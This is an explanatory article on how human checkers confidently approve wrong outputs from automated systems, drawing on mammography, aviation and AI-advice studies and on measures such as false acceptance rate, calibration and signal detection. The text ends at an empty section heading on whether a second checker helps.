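# Confident approval of flawed outputs by human checkers of automated systems

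## What is confident approval of a flawed output?

Organisations often have a person check an automated system's output before acting on it. For example, a radiologist looks at a scan that software has already analysed, a pilot assesses a flight computer's warning, or a programmer reads code from a language model. This person, the checker, can accept the output, change it or reject it. Confident approval of a flawed output occurs when the checker accepts a wrong output and feels sure that it is right. Researchers have studied checkers' acceptance of wrong outputs for decades, in industrial control rooms and cockpits and later in hospitals, but they have measured checkers' confidence much less often.

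Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, asked ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with commercial AI software that marks suspicious regions. The researchers had deliberately included many mammograms that the software got wrong. It had failed to mark cancers on 14 and had marked 14 normal ones, for an error rate of 47 percent. Of the 14 cancers the software missed, the median reader caught 71 percent unaided and 39 percent with the software.

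For each of those missed cancers, the software made an error by not marking the tumour, before any reader looked at the screen. If a reader also finds nothing to follow up, that is a false acceptance, meaning the approval of a wrong output. One reader might move on without a second thought, while another might pause over a patch of dense tissue and decide that the software is probably right. Only the first reader, who felt sure, has made a confident false acceptance. Taib and colleagues recorded decisions and eye movements but no confidence ratings, so their figures measure acceptance without distinguishing between these two readers.

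People can accept an output that they openly doubt, so acceptance alone does not show that they trust it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers on software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Many respondents did not think such tools were especially reliable but still preferred to use them, because following the score exposed them to less personal and professional risk.

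### Bainbridge and the job of watching

The worry about human checkers is older than AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on the control of industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation tends to leave people with a job they can no longer do well. She wrote that designers automate because they regard the human operator as unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator must still monitor the automatic control and take over when it is not working.

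Taking over requires skills that automation gives the operator no chance to practise. Manual skills fade without use. Operators develop knowledge of how the plant behaves only by using it and getting feedback, and they recall it quickly only if they use it often. An operator in active control also has an up-to-date mental picture of the plant's state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture, but an operator responding to a sudden failure doesn't have that time.

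Drawing on attention experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators do not closely watch equipment that has run well for a long time. Requiring them to keep a written log does not solve this, because, she wrote, people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

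Her more fundamental point is that even perfect attention would not let the watcher verify the computer's decisions. The computer has the job because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the person cannot check its decisions step by step as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgment was not good enough to make the decision, it is odd to rely on it for approval, and Bainbridge called the watcher's job "an impossible task".

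The paper is an argument, with no experiment of its own, and parts of it apply poorly to other work. Radiologists have time to examine a mammogram because the image doesn't change, and they read mammograms for a living, so their skills don't decline from disuse as a plant operator's do. A programmer can check code by running it. The part about acceptability applies better to other work. A checker who cannot redo the work has to judge the output by how it looks, and will pass a wrong output that looks right.

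### Automation bias and related errors

The usual name for the problem, "automation bias", came out of aviation research in the 1990s. Kathleen Mosier, at the NASA Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, studied what people do when a computer aid gives them bad guidance or none. The phrase was in a paper's title by 1996, when *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) discussed the bias and possible countermeasures. Two years later, in a study of pilots flying test scenarios, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues still described it as "recently documented". They defined it as the errors that result when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Later writers mostly use the term for the tendency behind those errors, which is to follow the system's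 output instead of searching for evidence and weighing it.

Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, distinguishes two kinds of error. A commission error happens when someone acts on a wrong automated output without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the system did not report it. Because people also miss problems without automation, Skitka compared students who had an automated aid with students who had none. Those with the aid missed more of the same events.

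The missed cancers in the mammography study fit the description of omission errors. The matching commission error would be to call a healthy woman back because the software had marked normal tissue. But on the 14 normal mammograms that carried false marks, the readers' median specificity (the share of normal cases that a reader correctly leaves alone) rose from 21 percent without the software to 39 percent with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the software had placed three marks. Six of the ten readers saw something suspicious there when unaided, and only two did when shown the marks.

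So false marks apparently did less damage than missing ones. But all ten readers did the unaided round first. If they had become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, which is the pattern Taib and colleagues found. The median reader had also missed 29 percent of those cancers without the software. Some of the drop from 71 to 39 percent probably reflects reliance on the software, but the study's design makes it impossible to tell how much.

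Complacency, a related idea, is reduced monitoring of a system that the operator believes to be reliable. In most definitions, according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than the task requires, and performs worse as a result. Complacency is thus a pattern of monitoring over hours or months, whereas automation bias appears in a particular decision. The distinction is not sharp. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, observed that researchers had usually treated the two separately, and proposed a single model for both.

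Neither term implies that the checker feels certain. Three others come closer:

- False assurance is unwarranted confidence that nothing is wrong. A system's "all clear" can produce it, and so can the mere fact that a check took place. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.
- Overconfidence is confidence that exceeds accuracy. If a checker is 95 percent sure of each approval and 80 percent of the approvals turn out right, the checker is overconfident. It takes a run of judgments to show this.
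- The illusion of explanatory depth is the belief that one understands how something works in more detail than one really does.

### Why certainty makes a wrong approval worse

A reader who is sure has no reason to look again, ask a colleague or order another image, as a hesitant reader might, so the search ends with the error still in place. The eye-tracking data from the mammography study offer weak evidence of this. On the cancers that the software had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the software and 0.47 without it. The researchers interpreted the difference as "reduced search effort" (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). The difference is small, and gaze is not a direct measure of confidence, since a reader may also look less because she is tired or in a hurry.

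A confident approval also gives the next person no warning that the output might be wrong. If a report calls a scan probably clear but notes some uncertainty about the left side, the next doctor knows where to look, which they wouldn't if it just said "clear". The checker may also be unaware of their own bias. An AuntMinnieEurope opinion piece, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, describes automation bias as "invisible from the inside", unlike fatigue, which a radiologist can feel coming on.

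Confident approval can also mislead people who rely on the check without having seen it. A patient who hears that both the software and a radiologist found nothing will naturally count two opinions, but there is only one if the radiologist's opinion came from the software. An approval is evidence that an output is right only to the extent that the checker would have refused a wrong one, and an outsider cannot see whether that is so. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, raises the related concern that automation bias erodes a user's ability to control an AI system in any meaningful way. The arrangement can still look safe because the user formally keeps the power to reject the output.

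Doubt is useful when a checker has more of it about wrong outputs than about right ones. A checker who hedges every approval equally gives no useful warning, because the hedging doesn't help anyone tell which outputs are wrong.

### When accepting a wrong output is reasonable

Suppose a system is right on 98 of every 100 cases. A checker working alone would be right on 90, and she can't tell which two of the system's outputs are wrong. She should accept every output, because that lets two errors through, whereas using her own judgment every time would let through ten. If she reports being 98 percent sure each time, her confidence matches the system's accuracy. Two of her approvals are still confident false acceptances, but neither is a sign of bias or overconfidence.

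However, the hundred outputs still contain the same two errors after her review, so an employer who pays for it gets nothing. This example illustrates Bainbridge's problem with numbers. Although it is sensible for the checker to defer, it was a mistake to expect her approval to provide safety.

Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational, particularly where a system clearly outperforms people on tasks that people cannot verify in a reasonable amount of time. For them, following a wrong output counts as automation bias only if evidence against it was accessible, meaning that someone with the training the role requires could have recognised the contradiction with proper effort. Evidence in the system that would take too much time or effort to reach does not count. They apply this to reports that Israeli military analysts spent only seconds on some of the targets proposed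 by an AI system called Lavender during the Gaza war. If the analysts had no time to verify, they argue, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias, and the blame lies with whoever set up the work rather than with the analysts' judgment.

Among checkers who had access to evidence, Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish those who never consulted it (weak automation bias) from those who consulted it and followed the system anyway (strong automation bias). *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs* reports an example of strong automation bias, in which a physician correctly identified a lung cancer, then withdrew the finding because the software had missed it. In the same study, physicians also corrected their own misses when the software was right. The withdrawn finding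 alone doesn't show whether that physician's habit of deferring did more harm than good.

Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI assistance, the experts replaced their own assessment with the software's. The change improved accuracy in 29 of those cases and replaced a correct evaluation with an erroneous one in 38. The 38 are about 7 percent of all the assisted estimates, including those where the software was right, so this figure is not the share of wrong outputs that the experts accepted. The difference between 38 and 29 is also small enough that chance could easily produce it even if deferring helped as often as it hurt.

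The pathologists may have had little confidence in their own estimates, in which case relying on the software might have been sensible. The experiment did not control for confidence, so its data cannot show whether this was the case. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that a checker's self-confidence does not determine whether the checker is biased. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant is likely creditworthy but rates his confidence at only two out of four. A scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that its data underrepresent people with irregular gig-economy incomes like the applicant's, but he follows the score anyway, citing his good past experience with the system. They argue that his low confidence does not excuse him, because he knew why the score might be wrong. On their account, he would still be biased even if he had misgivings about the score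 when he followed it.

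## How is misplaced certainty measured?

A count of wrong approvals means little until someone divides it by a total. Dividing by the number of wrong outputs gives the false acceptance rate, and dividing by the number of approvals gives the false trust rate. With the vertical bar standing for "given that", the formulas are:

- False acceptance rate = P(accepted | wrong) = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs
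- False trust rate = P(wrong | accepted) = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all outputs accepted

The false acceptance rate measures how often a checker approves errors. The false trust rate is more useful to someone who receives an approved output and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. This second rate depends on the system as well as the checker, because a system that rarely errs gives even a careless checker few errors to approve.

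Suppose a checker accepts 80 percent of wrong outputs and 93 percent of right ones. Here are her results on 1,000 outputs from a fairly reliable system and on 1,000 from a system that is wrong half the time:

| | 5% error rate | 50% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 500 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 40 | 400 |
| Right outputs accepted | about 884 | 465 |
| All approvals | about 924 | 865 |
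| False acceptance rate | 80% | 80% |
| False trust rate | 4.3% | 46% |

She behaves identically in both cases, yet the false trust rate is more than ten times as high with the unreliable system. The 4.3 percent rate is low mostly because only 5 percent of those outputs were wrong before she checked them.

If e is the error rate, a the false acceptance rate and r the share of right outputs accepted, the false trust rate is e·a ÷ (e·a + (1 − e)·r). Because this rate depends on e, a false trust rate from an experiment carries over to a workplace only if the error rates are similar. The two measures can also produce different rankings. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), which introduced the false trust rate, found that the way of presenting answers with the highest false trust rate did not have the highest false acceptance rate.

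Neither rate measures the checker's confidence. To measure confident false acceptance, a researcher must also ask how sure the checker is of each approval and set a cut-off for what counts as sure. If the checker in the example reports at least 90 percent confidence in half of her 40 false acceptances, she has confidently accepted 20 of the 50 wrong outputs, or 40 percent. A lower cut-off could give a higher figure, so studies must use the same cut-off to be compared.

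Most studies lack the data needed to calculate how often people confidently approve flawed outputs. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Thirteen reported how often people followed wrong advice, but only eight recorded how confident participants were in their decisions.

### Confidence and accuracy

The simplest measure of overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, which comes to 15 percentage points for the checker mentioned earlier who was 95 percent sure and right 80 percent of the time. But too much confidence on hard cases can cancel out too little on easy ones in this average. A calibration curve avoids this by grouping judgments by stated confidence and plotting the share that were right in each group. If the checker is perfectly calibrated, 70 percent of the judgments she made with 70 percent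 confidence are right, and likewise at every other level, so the points all fall on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence.

The Brier score measures how closely stated probabilities match outcomes. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of being right and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the judgment was right and 0 if it was wrong. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers "50 percent" scores 0.25. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used it to choose between ways of estimating an AI model's confidence, and the best method scored 0.174.

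None of these measures isolates a checker's ability to be less confident in wrong outputs than in right ones. A checker might approve ten outputs, six right and four wrong. If the software then gets a more polished layout, she might approve the same ten again but feel 20 points more confident in each, which leaves the gap between her confidence in the right outputs and in the wrong ones unchanged.

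| | Confidence in the six right outputs (%) | Confidence in the four wrong outputs (%) | Mean | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old layout | 50, 60, 60, 70, 70, 80 | 50, 60, 60, 70 | 63 | 0.225 |
| New layout | 70, 80, 80, 90, 90, 100 | 70, 80, 80, 90 | 83 | 0.277 |

Her accuracy has stayed at 60 percent, so her overconfidence has grown from 3 points to 23. She now rates at 80 the outputs she used to rate at 60, though only half of them are right. Her Brier score is now worse than if she had said "50 percent" every time. If 80 or more counts as sure, she has gone from no confident false acceptances to three.

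Her ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones has not changed. For a right output and a wrong output chosen at random, the chance that she rated the right one higher, counting a tie as half, is 65 percent under both layouts. Researchers call this chance the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. A value of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about which judgments are right, and 1 means that it perfectly separates right judgments from wrong ones. Xu and colleagues found values of about 0.5 for an AI model's confidence on tasks that involved detecting deception.

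A general rise in confidence can even look like an improvement. If the checker had started out 20 points underconfident, the new layout would have improved her calibration without making her any better at picking out the errors.

Fleming and Lau (2014) warn in *How to measure metacognition* that ordinary correlations between confidence and accuracy mix up how confident people are in general with how well they can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. A person who rates every answer low out of shyness may get a poor correlation despite knowing which answers are likely to be wrong. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* also separates the two. People can choose which end of a scale to use, so their average rating is no guide to this ability.

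AUROC accounts for a person's general reluctance to report high confidence, but it still depends on how hard the task is. Fleming and Lau point out that when a person is guessing, correct answers are due to chance, so introspection cannot identify them. They therefore prefer a measure that compares how well confidence separates right from wrong answers with the best separation possible at that level of performance. Checkers likewise need some ability to judge an output for their doubts about it to be useful.

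### Discrimination and the threshold for rejecting

Signal detection theory, a statistical model of yes-or-no decisions made on uncertain evidence, applies a similar separation to the decisions themselves. It assumes that wrong outputs look more suspicious to the checker on average than correct ones, though the two groups overlap, and that the checker rejects any output that looks more suspicious than some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

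Let H be the share of wrong outputs that she rejects (hits) and F the share of right outputs that she rejects (false alarms). The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0. Then:

- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

The checker in the first example rejects 20 percent of wrong outputs and 7 percent of right ones. Her d′ is −0.84 − (−1.48), or about 0.63, which is poor. Her c is 1.16, which means she is reluctant to reject anything.

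Now suppose a stern memo moves her threshold to the midpoint, so that c is 0 and d′ stays at 0.63. She rejects 62 percent of wrong outputs and 38 percent of right ones. In 1,000 outputs with a 5 percent error rate, she catches 31 errors instead of 10, but she also rejects about 357 good outputs instead of 67. A study that reported only her false acceptance rate, which falls from 80 to 38 percent, would make the memo look like a success because it would leave out the extra rejections. Rejecting more good outputs may be worthwhile if errors are dangerous enough, but the memo has not made her any better at spotting errors. If she instead caught half of the errors while still rejecting only 7 percent of the good outputs, her d′ would rise to 1.48.

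Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a shift of this sort in an experiment in which 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some of them received recommendations from an AI that was wrong 30 percent of the time. These participants needed less evidence to call a theme present than people who had no help (c was lower by 0.19 to 0.34), but neither their d′ nor their accuracy differed significantly. These figures concern decisions rather than confidence. They are also not false acceptance rates, because c here describes readiness to answer "yes" whatever the AI recommended. Each person judged only ten sets in each half of the experiment, so a modest effect on d′ could have gone undetected.

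The criterion can also shift towards rejecting too much. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models, rather than people, review recommendations, half of which were wrong. When they added longer descriptions of how a recommendation had supposedly been verified, the models rejected more correct work, and overall accuracy fell from 80 to 70 percent, though d′ did not fall. One model's confidence was not a useful sign of these errors, averaging 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

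Researchers define a hit differently, so values of c from different papers may not be directly comparable. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting right advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. Under that convention, the reluctant checker above would have the same d′ but a c of −1.16.

The formula can also fail when a session contains few errors. If there are three and the checker misses all of them, H is 0 and z(H) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual correction, which is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors. That turns 0 out of 3 into 0.5 out of 4, or 12.5 percent. The formula then works, but most of the resulting estimate comes from the correction.

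A low d′ also does not show that the checker was lazy. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which treats the monitoring of AI systems as signal detection, lists the person's ability to detect the relevant cues as one precondition. If the screen shows nothing that distinguishes a wrong output from a right one, no decision threshold will help the checker tell them apart.

### Scoring right and wrong advice separately

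When a person's final answer matches the AI's right answer, the AI may have persuaded her, or she may have thought so all along. To distinguish these cases, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask for an answer before showing the advice and again afterwards. They then calculate two scores:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's right answer, out of all cases in which she was wrong at first and the AI was right.
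- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept her own right answer, out of all cases in which she was right at first and the AI was wrong.

A person who followed all advice would score 100 percent on AI reliance and zero on self-reliance, and a person who ignored it all would score the reverse. In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was wrong on half of the reviews shown. The 100 participants who received plain advice scored 30 percent on AI reliance, which is how often they switched to the right answer when they could have. They scored 72 percent on self-reliance, meaning that when they were right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 72 percent of the time and gave it up the other 28 percent.

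That 28 percent is not a false acceptance rate, because it excludes false acceptances in which the person and the AI made the same mistake from the start. There were probably many of these, since participants were right only 55.5 percent of the time before seeing the advice. Having to commit to an answer first may also make people more independent. Someone reviewing an AI-written summary at work usually has no first answer to defend.

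Scoring correct and incorrect advice separately can show differences that a single accuracy figure does not. Xu and colleagues showed people an AI model's two most likely answers to questions on which the model was unsure and was wrong about 62 percent of the time. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent overall. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had got right, but by only 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on questions it had got wrong. Seeing the model's answers mostly helped people by giving them right answers to adopt, and did much less, if anything, to help them reject wrong ones.

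### Telling bias from sensible deference

According to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a common definition of appropriate reliance is agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. That standard depends on outcomes people could not see when they decided. For example, the checker described earlier, who sensibly accepts everything from a system that outperforms her, has a false acceptance rate of 100 percent.

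*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the best threshold. The checker should reject an output if what she sees is more than β* times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one, where

β* = (P(right) ÷ P(wrong)) × (cost of rejecting a right output ÷ cost of accepting a wrong one)

and each cost is the difference between handling that case badly and handling it well. With a 5 percent error rate, the first ratio is 19. If accepting a wrong output costs nine times as much as rejecting a right one, β* is about 2.1, which happens to be the threshold of the checker in the first table. Given how poorly she tells right from wrong, accepting 80 percent of the errors is about the best she can do. With the same costs and a 50 percent error rate, β* falls to about 0.11, and she should reject nearly everything. Identical behaviour is sensible in one setting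 and reckless in the other.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure how much a person loses by deferring badly. They start with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and who knows how likely each answer is to be right. They then calculate how well this decision-maker would do if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the participants did. Suppose the ideal decision-maker gets 90 cases out of 100 right, or 87 under that restriction, and the participants get 78. Then 3 of the 12 lost cases come from following the AI too often or too rarely. The other 9 come from following it in the wrong cases, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss.

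People working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow it too little. Yet case-by-case scoring tends to find that most of their mistakes come from following it when it was wrong. Both can be true if people reject some of the AI's correct answers while accepting many of its wrong ones.

However, the ideal decision-maker knows things that real participants may not. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was right on 86 percent of reviews in general, but they showed participants a selection in which it was wrong half the time, and did not tell them how accurate it was. A participant who guessed 86 percent would have followed the AI more often than was best in the experiment. It would be unfair to score that person as biased, since the guess matched the AI's general accuracy and was wrong only for the selected reviews.

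### Limits of laboratory designs

Researchers include so many errors because participants would otherwise see too few of them. At a 5 percent error rate, a participant who checks 20 outputs would see one wrong output on average, so an experiment would need a very large number of participants to measure misplaced certainty. Palod and colleagues gave each participant eight answers, four of them wrong, and argued that with a nearly perfect model, false trust would be rare whether or not people evaluated the answers.

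Recalculating a false trust rate for a lower error rate assumes that checkers would behave the same way when errors are rarer, which they probably wouldn't. People who keep finding mistakes have good reason to reject outputs more readily than people who have seen 300 good ones in a row. False acceptance rates from experiments with many errors may therefore be too low for workplaces where errors are rare.

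Participants also know they are in a study. If they suspect it is about catching mistakes, they may look harder than they would at work. But little depends on their answers. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each correct decision, whereas a radiologist who misses a cancer may harm a patient and face a lawsuit. The direction of the overall effect is hard to guess, especially since 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI.

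How researchers ask about confidence also matters. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* describes two ways of measuring calibration, in which participants either estimate at the end how many items they got right or rate each answer as they go. A person who estimates 75 percent and scored 75 percent is well calibrated by the first measure, but she may have felt certain of the answers she got wrong. Only ratings of individual outputs can identify a confident false acceptance, but asking "how sure are you?" after every output may itself prompt second thoughts.

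The wording of the scale limits what researchers can calculate. Schemmer and colleagues asked for confidence on a seven-point scale before and after the advice. Such ratings can show whether people felt surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones, but 6 out of 7 is not a probability, so it can't be used in a calibration curve or a Brier score. After all the reviews, they also asked about trust in the system as a whole, such as whether participants thought they could trust the AI. A person can trust a system in general but doubt a particular output, or the reverse.

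### Seeded errors in real work

Studying people at their actual jobs avoids some of these problems, but nobody knows which of the approved outputs are wrong. Some errors surface later through complaints or accidents, and others never do. To measure how often checkers miss errors, an organisation can slip known mistakes, called seeded errors, in among the ordinary outputs. If checkers approve 8 of 20 seeded errors, their estimated false acceptance rate is 40 percent, although with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 64 percent. To learn whether the checkers were confident, the organisation must also have them rate their confidence at the time of each approval. It must also intercept the seeded errors before they take effect.

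Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, discuss ways to test the human oversight that the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has heard of automation bias, or could watch overseers at work for a set period and record whether they catch wrong outputs. Langer and colleagues note that checklists are cheap, but ineffective oversight may still pass them. They add that tests of overseers at work need expert staff, may not transfer from one workplace to another, and might need repeating whenever the software or the personnel changes. They report no trial of either method.

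Seeded errors alone measure only false acceptance. A checker who rejects all 20 seeded errors may be perceptive or may reject almost everything, and telling which requires a sample of outputs known to be right. Seeded errors also do not give the false trust rate, which depends on how often the system itself errs. Frequent seeding may make checkers more watchful than usual.

The most serious gap in tests that use planted errors is that they leave out mistakes nobody in the organisation would recognise, because somebody has to think of each error and know that it is wrong. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the AI reviewers caught more than 99 percent of the planted errors, but the evidence against each one was always on display, and they caution that the result does not extend to concealed errors. A checker who catches every misplaced decimal point may still approve a plausible answer that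 rests on a false assumption. Some outputs also have no agreed right answer. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that no decision can satisfy at once. An auditor who wanted to plant an unfair decision would first have to choose a definition.

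## What did studies of pilots find?

Flight simulators suit experiments with planted errors because the experimenter decides when the automation will be wrong, nobody gets hurt, and the other instruments show what the right response would have been. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described such an experiment with professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. In some scenarios the automation failed to report a problem, and in others it gave the pilots wrong information.

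### A false fire alert

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, in which the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, even though the researchers had reminded them during preparation that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

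That is a false acceptance rate of nearly 100 percent, but it comes from a single alert that was always wrong, so it doesn't show how pilots treat alerts in general. The pilots' questionnaire answers count against the possible defence that obeying a doubtful alert is sensible because ignoring a real fire is worse than shutting down a healthy engine.

Some pilots also misremembered what they had seen. They justified the shutdown by citing several indicators that they "remembered" confirming the fire, but none of those indicators had been present. Mosier later called this "phantom memory", and *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) describes it as a finding of both the 1998 study and a 2001 study of crews. These false memories may explain how pilots could believe that an alert alone is not enough and still act on one, since they thought they had seen more. Mosier's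 explanation is that experience can lead pilots to see what they expect to see. A pilot who has learned that other signs accompany a fire message may supply those signs from memory.

Phantom memory is the closest these experiments come to showing confident false acceptance. But the pilots reported their memories only after the flight. A pilot might have had the false impression in the cockpit and felt sure of it, or he might have acted in doubt and filled in the missing signs later, when explaining himself. Asking pilots to rate their confidence at the moment of the shutdown could have distinguished these cases. Aviation Today also suggests that the pilots may have lacked confidence in themselves. A pilot who has not been following events closely may suspect that he has fallen behind, rather than that the computer is wrong.

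### Students with and without an aid

Since every pilot in that scenario had the alerting system, the result could not show whether they would have done better without it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made that comparison in an experiment published in 1999. Their participants were 80 undergraduates rather than pilots, who did a simplified flying task on a desktop computer. According to Skitka's report to NASA, participants used a joystick to track a moving circle, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red.

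Half of the participants also had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions on what to press. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong, but said that the gauges and the map were always accurate. There were 100 events over eight trials of about eight minutes each. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
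|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| Right responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Right responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The false acceptance rate was 41 percent for omission errors and 65 percent for commission errors. Neither rate measures confidence, because the researchers did not ask participants how sure they were of individual responses. Nearly a quarter of participants followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none.

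One group worked with the aid and another worked without it, unlike in the mammography study, so the order of the rounds cannot explain the difference between 41 and 3 percent.

Overall, though, participants did better with the aid. With it, they gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled correctly and about six fewer on the other 12. If those differences per event stayed the same, the aid would do more harm than good once it erred on more than about 20 percent of events. In practice, people would probably rely less on an aid that was wrong so often.

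The participants underestimated the aid's reliability. On average they thought that it announced 81 percent of events and that 82 percent of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94 percent for both. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, even though they believed that nearly one in five of its instructions was wrong.

Participants who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to follow more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66) and to miss more unannounced events (0.44). Those who estimated that the aid gave more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of them (−0.44). But participants answered these questions after the trials, so the higher estimates may have resulted from good checking rather than caused it, since participants who caught more wrong instructions knew of more mistakes.

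### Not looking, or looking and not believing

The students who followed wrong instructions may never have looked at the gauges (weak automation bias, in Jovchevski and colleagues' terms), or may have looked and believed the computer anyway (strong automation bias). To find out which, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario that made the conflict between computer and gauges impossible to overlook. They were to imagine flying a twin-engine airliner when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, which gave different reliability figures for the computer and the gauges.

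On average the students showed no preference for the computer. They mostly sided with whichever source was more reliable and split about evenly when the two were equal, although some students consistently favoured the computer and others the gauges. Skitka concluded that the commission errors in the earlier task came from failing to check the gauges. This is plausible, but the written scenario did more than remove the need to check them. The students also didn't have to hold a joystick steady while they decided, and they were told exactly how reliable each instrument was.

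Competing tasks matter a great deal. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulation. They did the tracking and managed the fuel by hand while automation monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the automation detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

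After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference. The sessions were too short to test Bainbridge's claim that people cannot keep watch for much more than half an hour. These results cover missed failures but don't include a measure of how sure people felt that the automation was working.

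In Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model, complacency and automation bias both begin when a person gives an automated task less attention than it needs. How much attention the task gets depends on the person, how reliable and consistent the system is, and what else there is to do. An inattentive person may skip a check, or look at a gauge without taking in what it shows.

Not checking the automation does no harm while it is right, but results in an omission or commission error when it fails. Each time an unchecked output turns out to be fine, the person has less reason to check the next one, while noticing a failure gives them more reason to check.

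The model fits the 1993 experiment well. It explains why people missed failures mainly when they had other work to do, and why they watched automation more closely when its performance kept changing. Unlike Skitka's explanation, it also accounts for people who look at contradictory evidence without registering it. A pilot who glances at a normal engine gauge and later recalls a sign of fire would be an example, though the phantom memories alone don't show that any pilot looked at the gauge.

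Pilots respond to contradictory evidence once they notice it. In a 2007 study, Mosier and other researchers found that when indicators conflicted, pilots took longer to diagnose problems, looked at more information and double-checked more often. Mosier writes that under time pressure, pilots searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses.

But attention explains why people accept an aid's output better than it explains how certain they are. Someone who never checks a gauge may be sure the aid is right or may not have thought about it.

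### Does a second person help?

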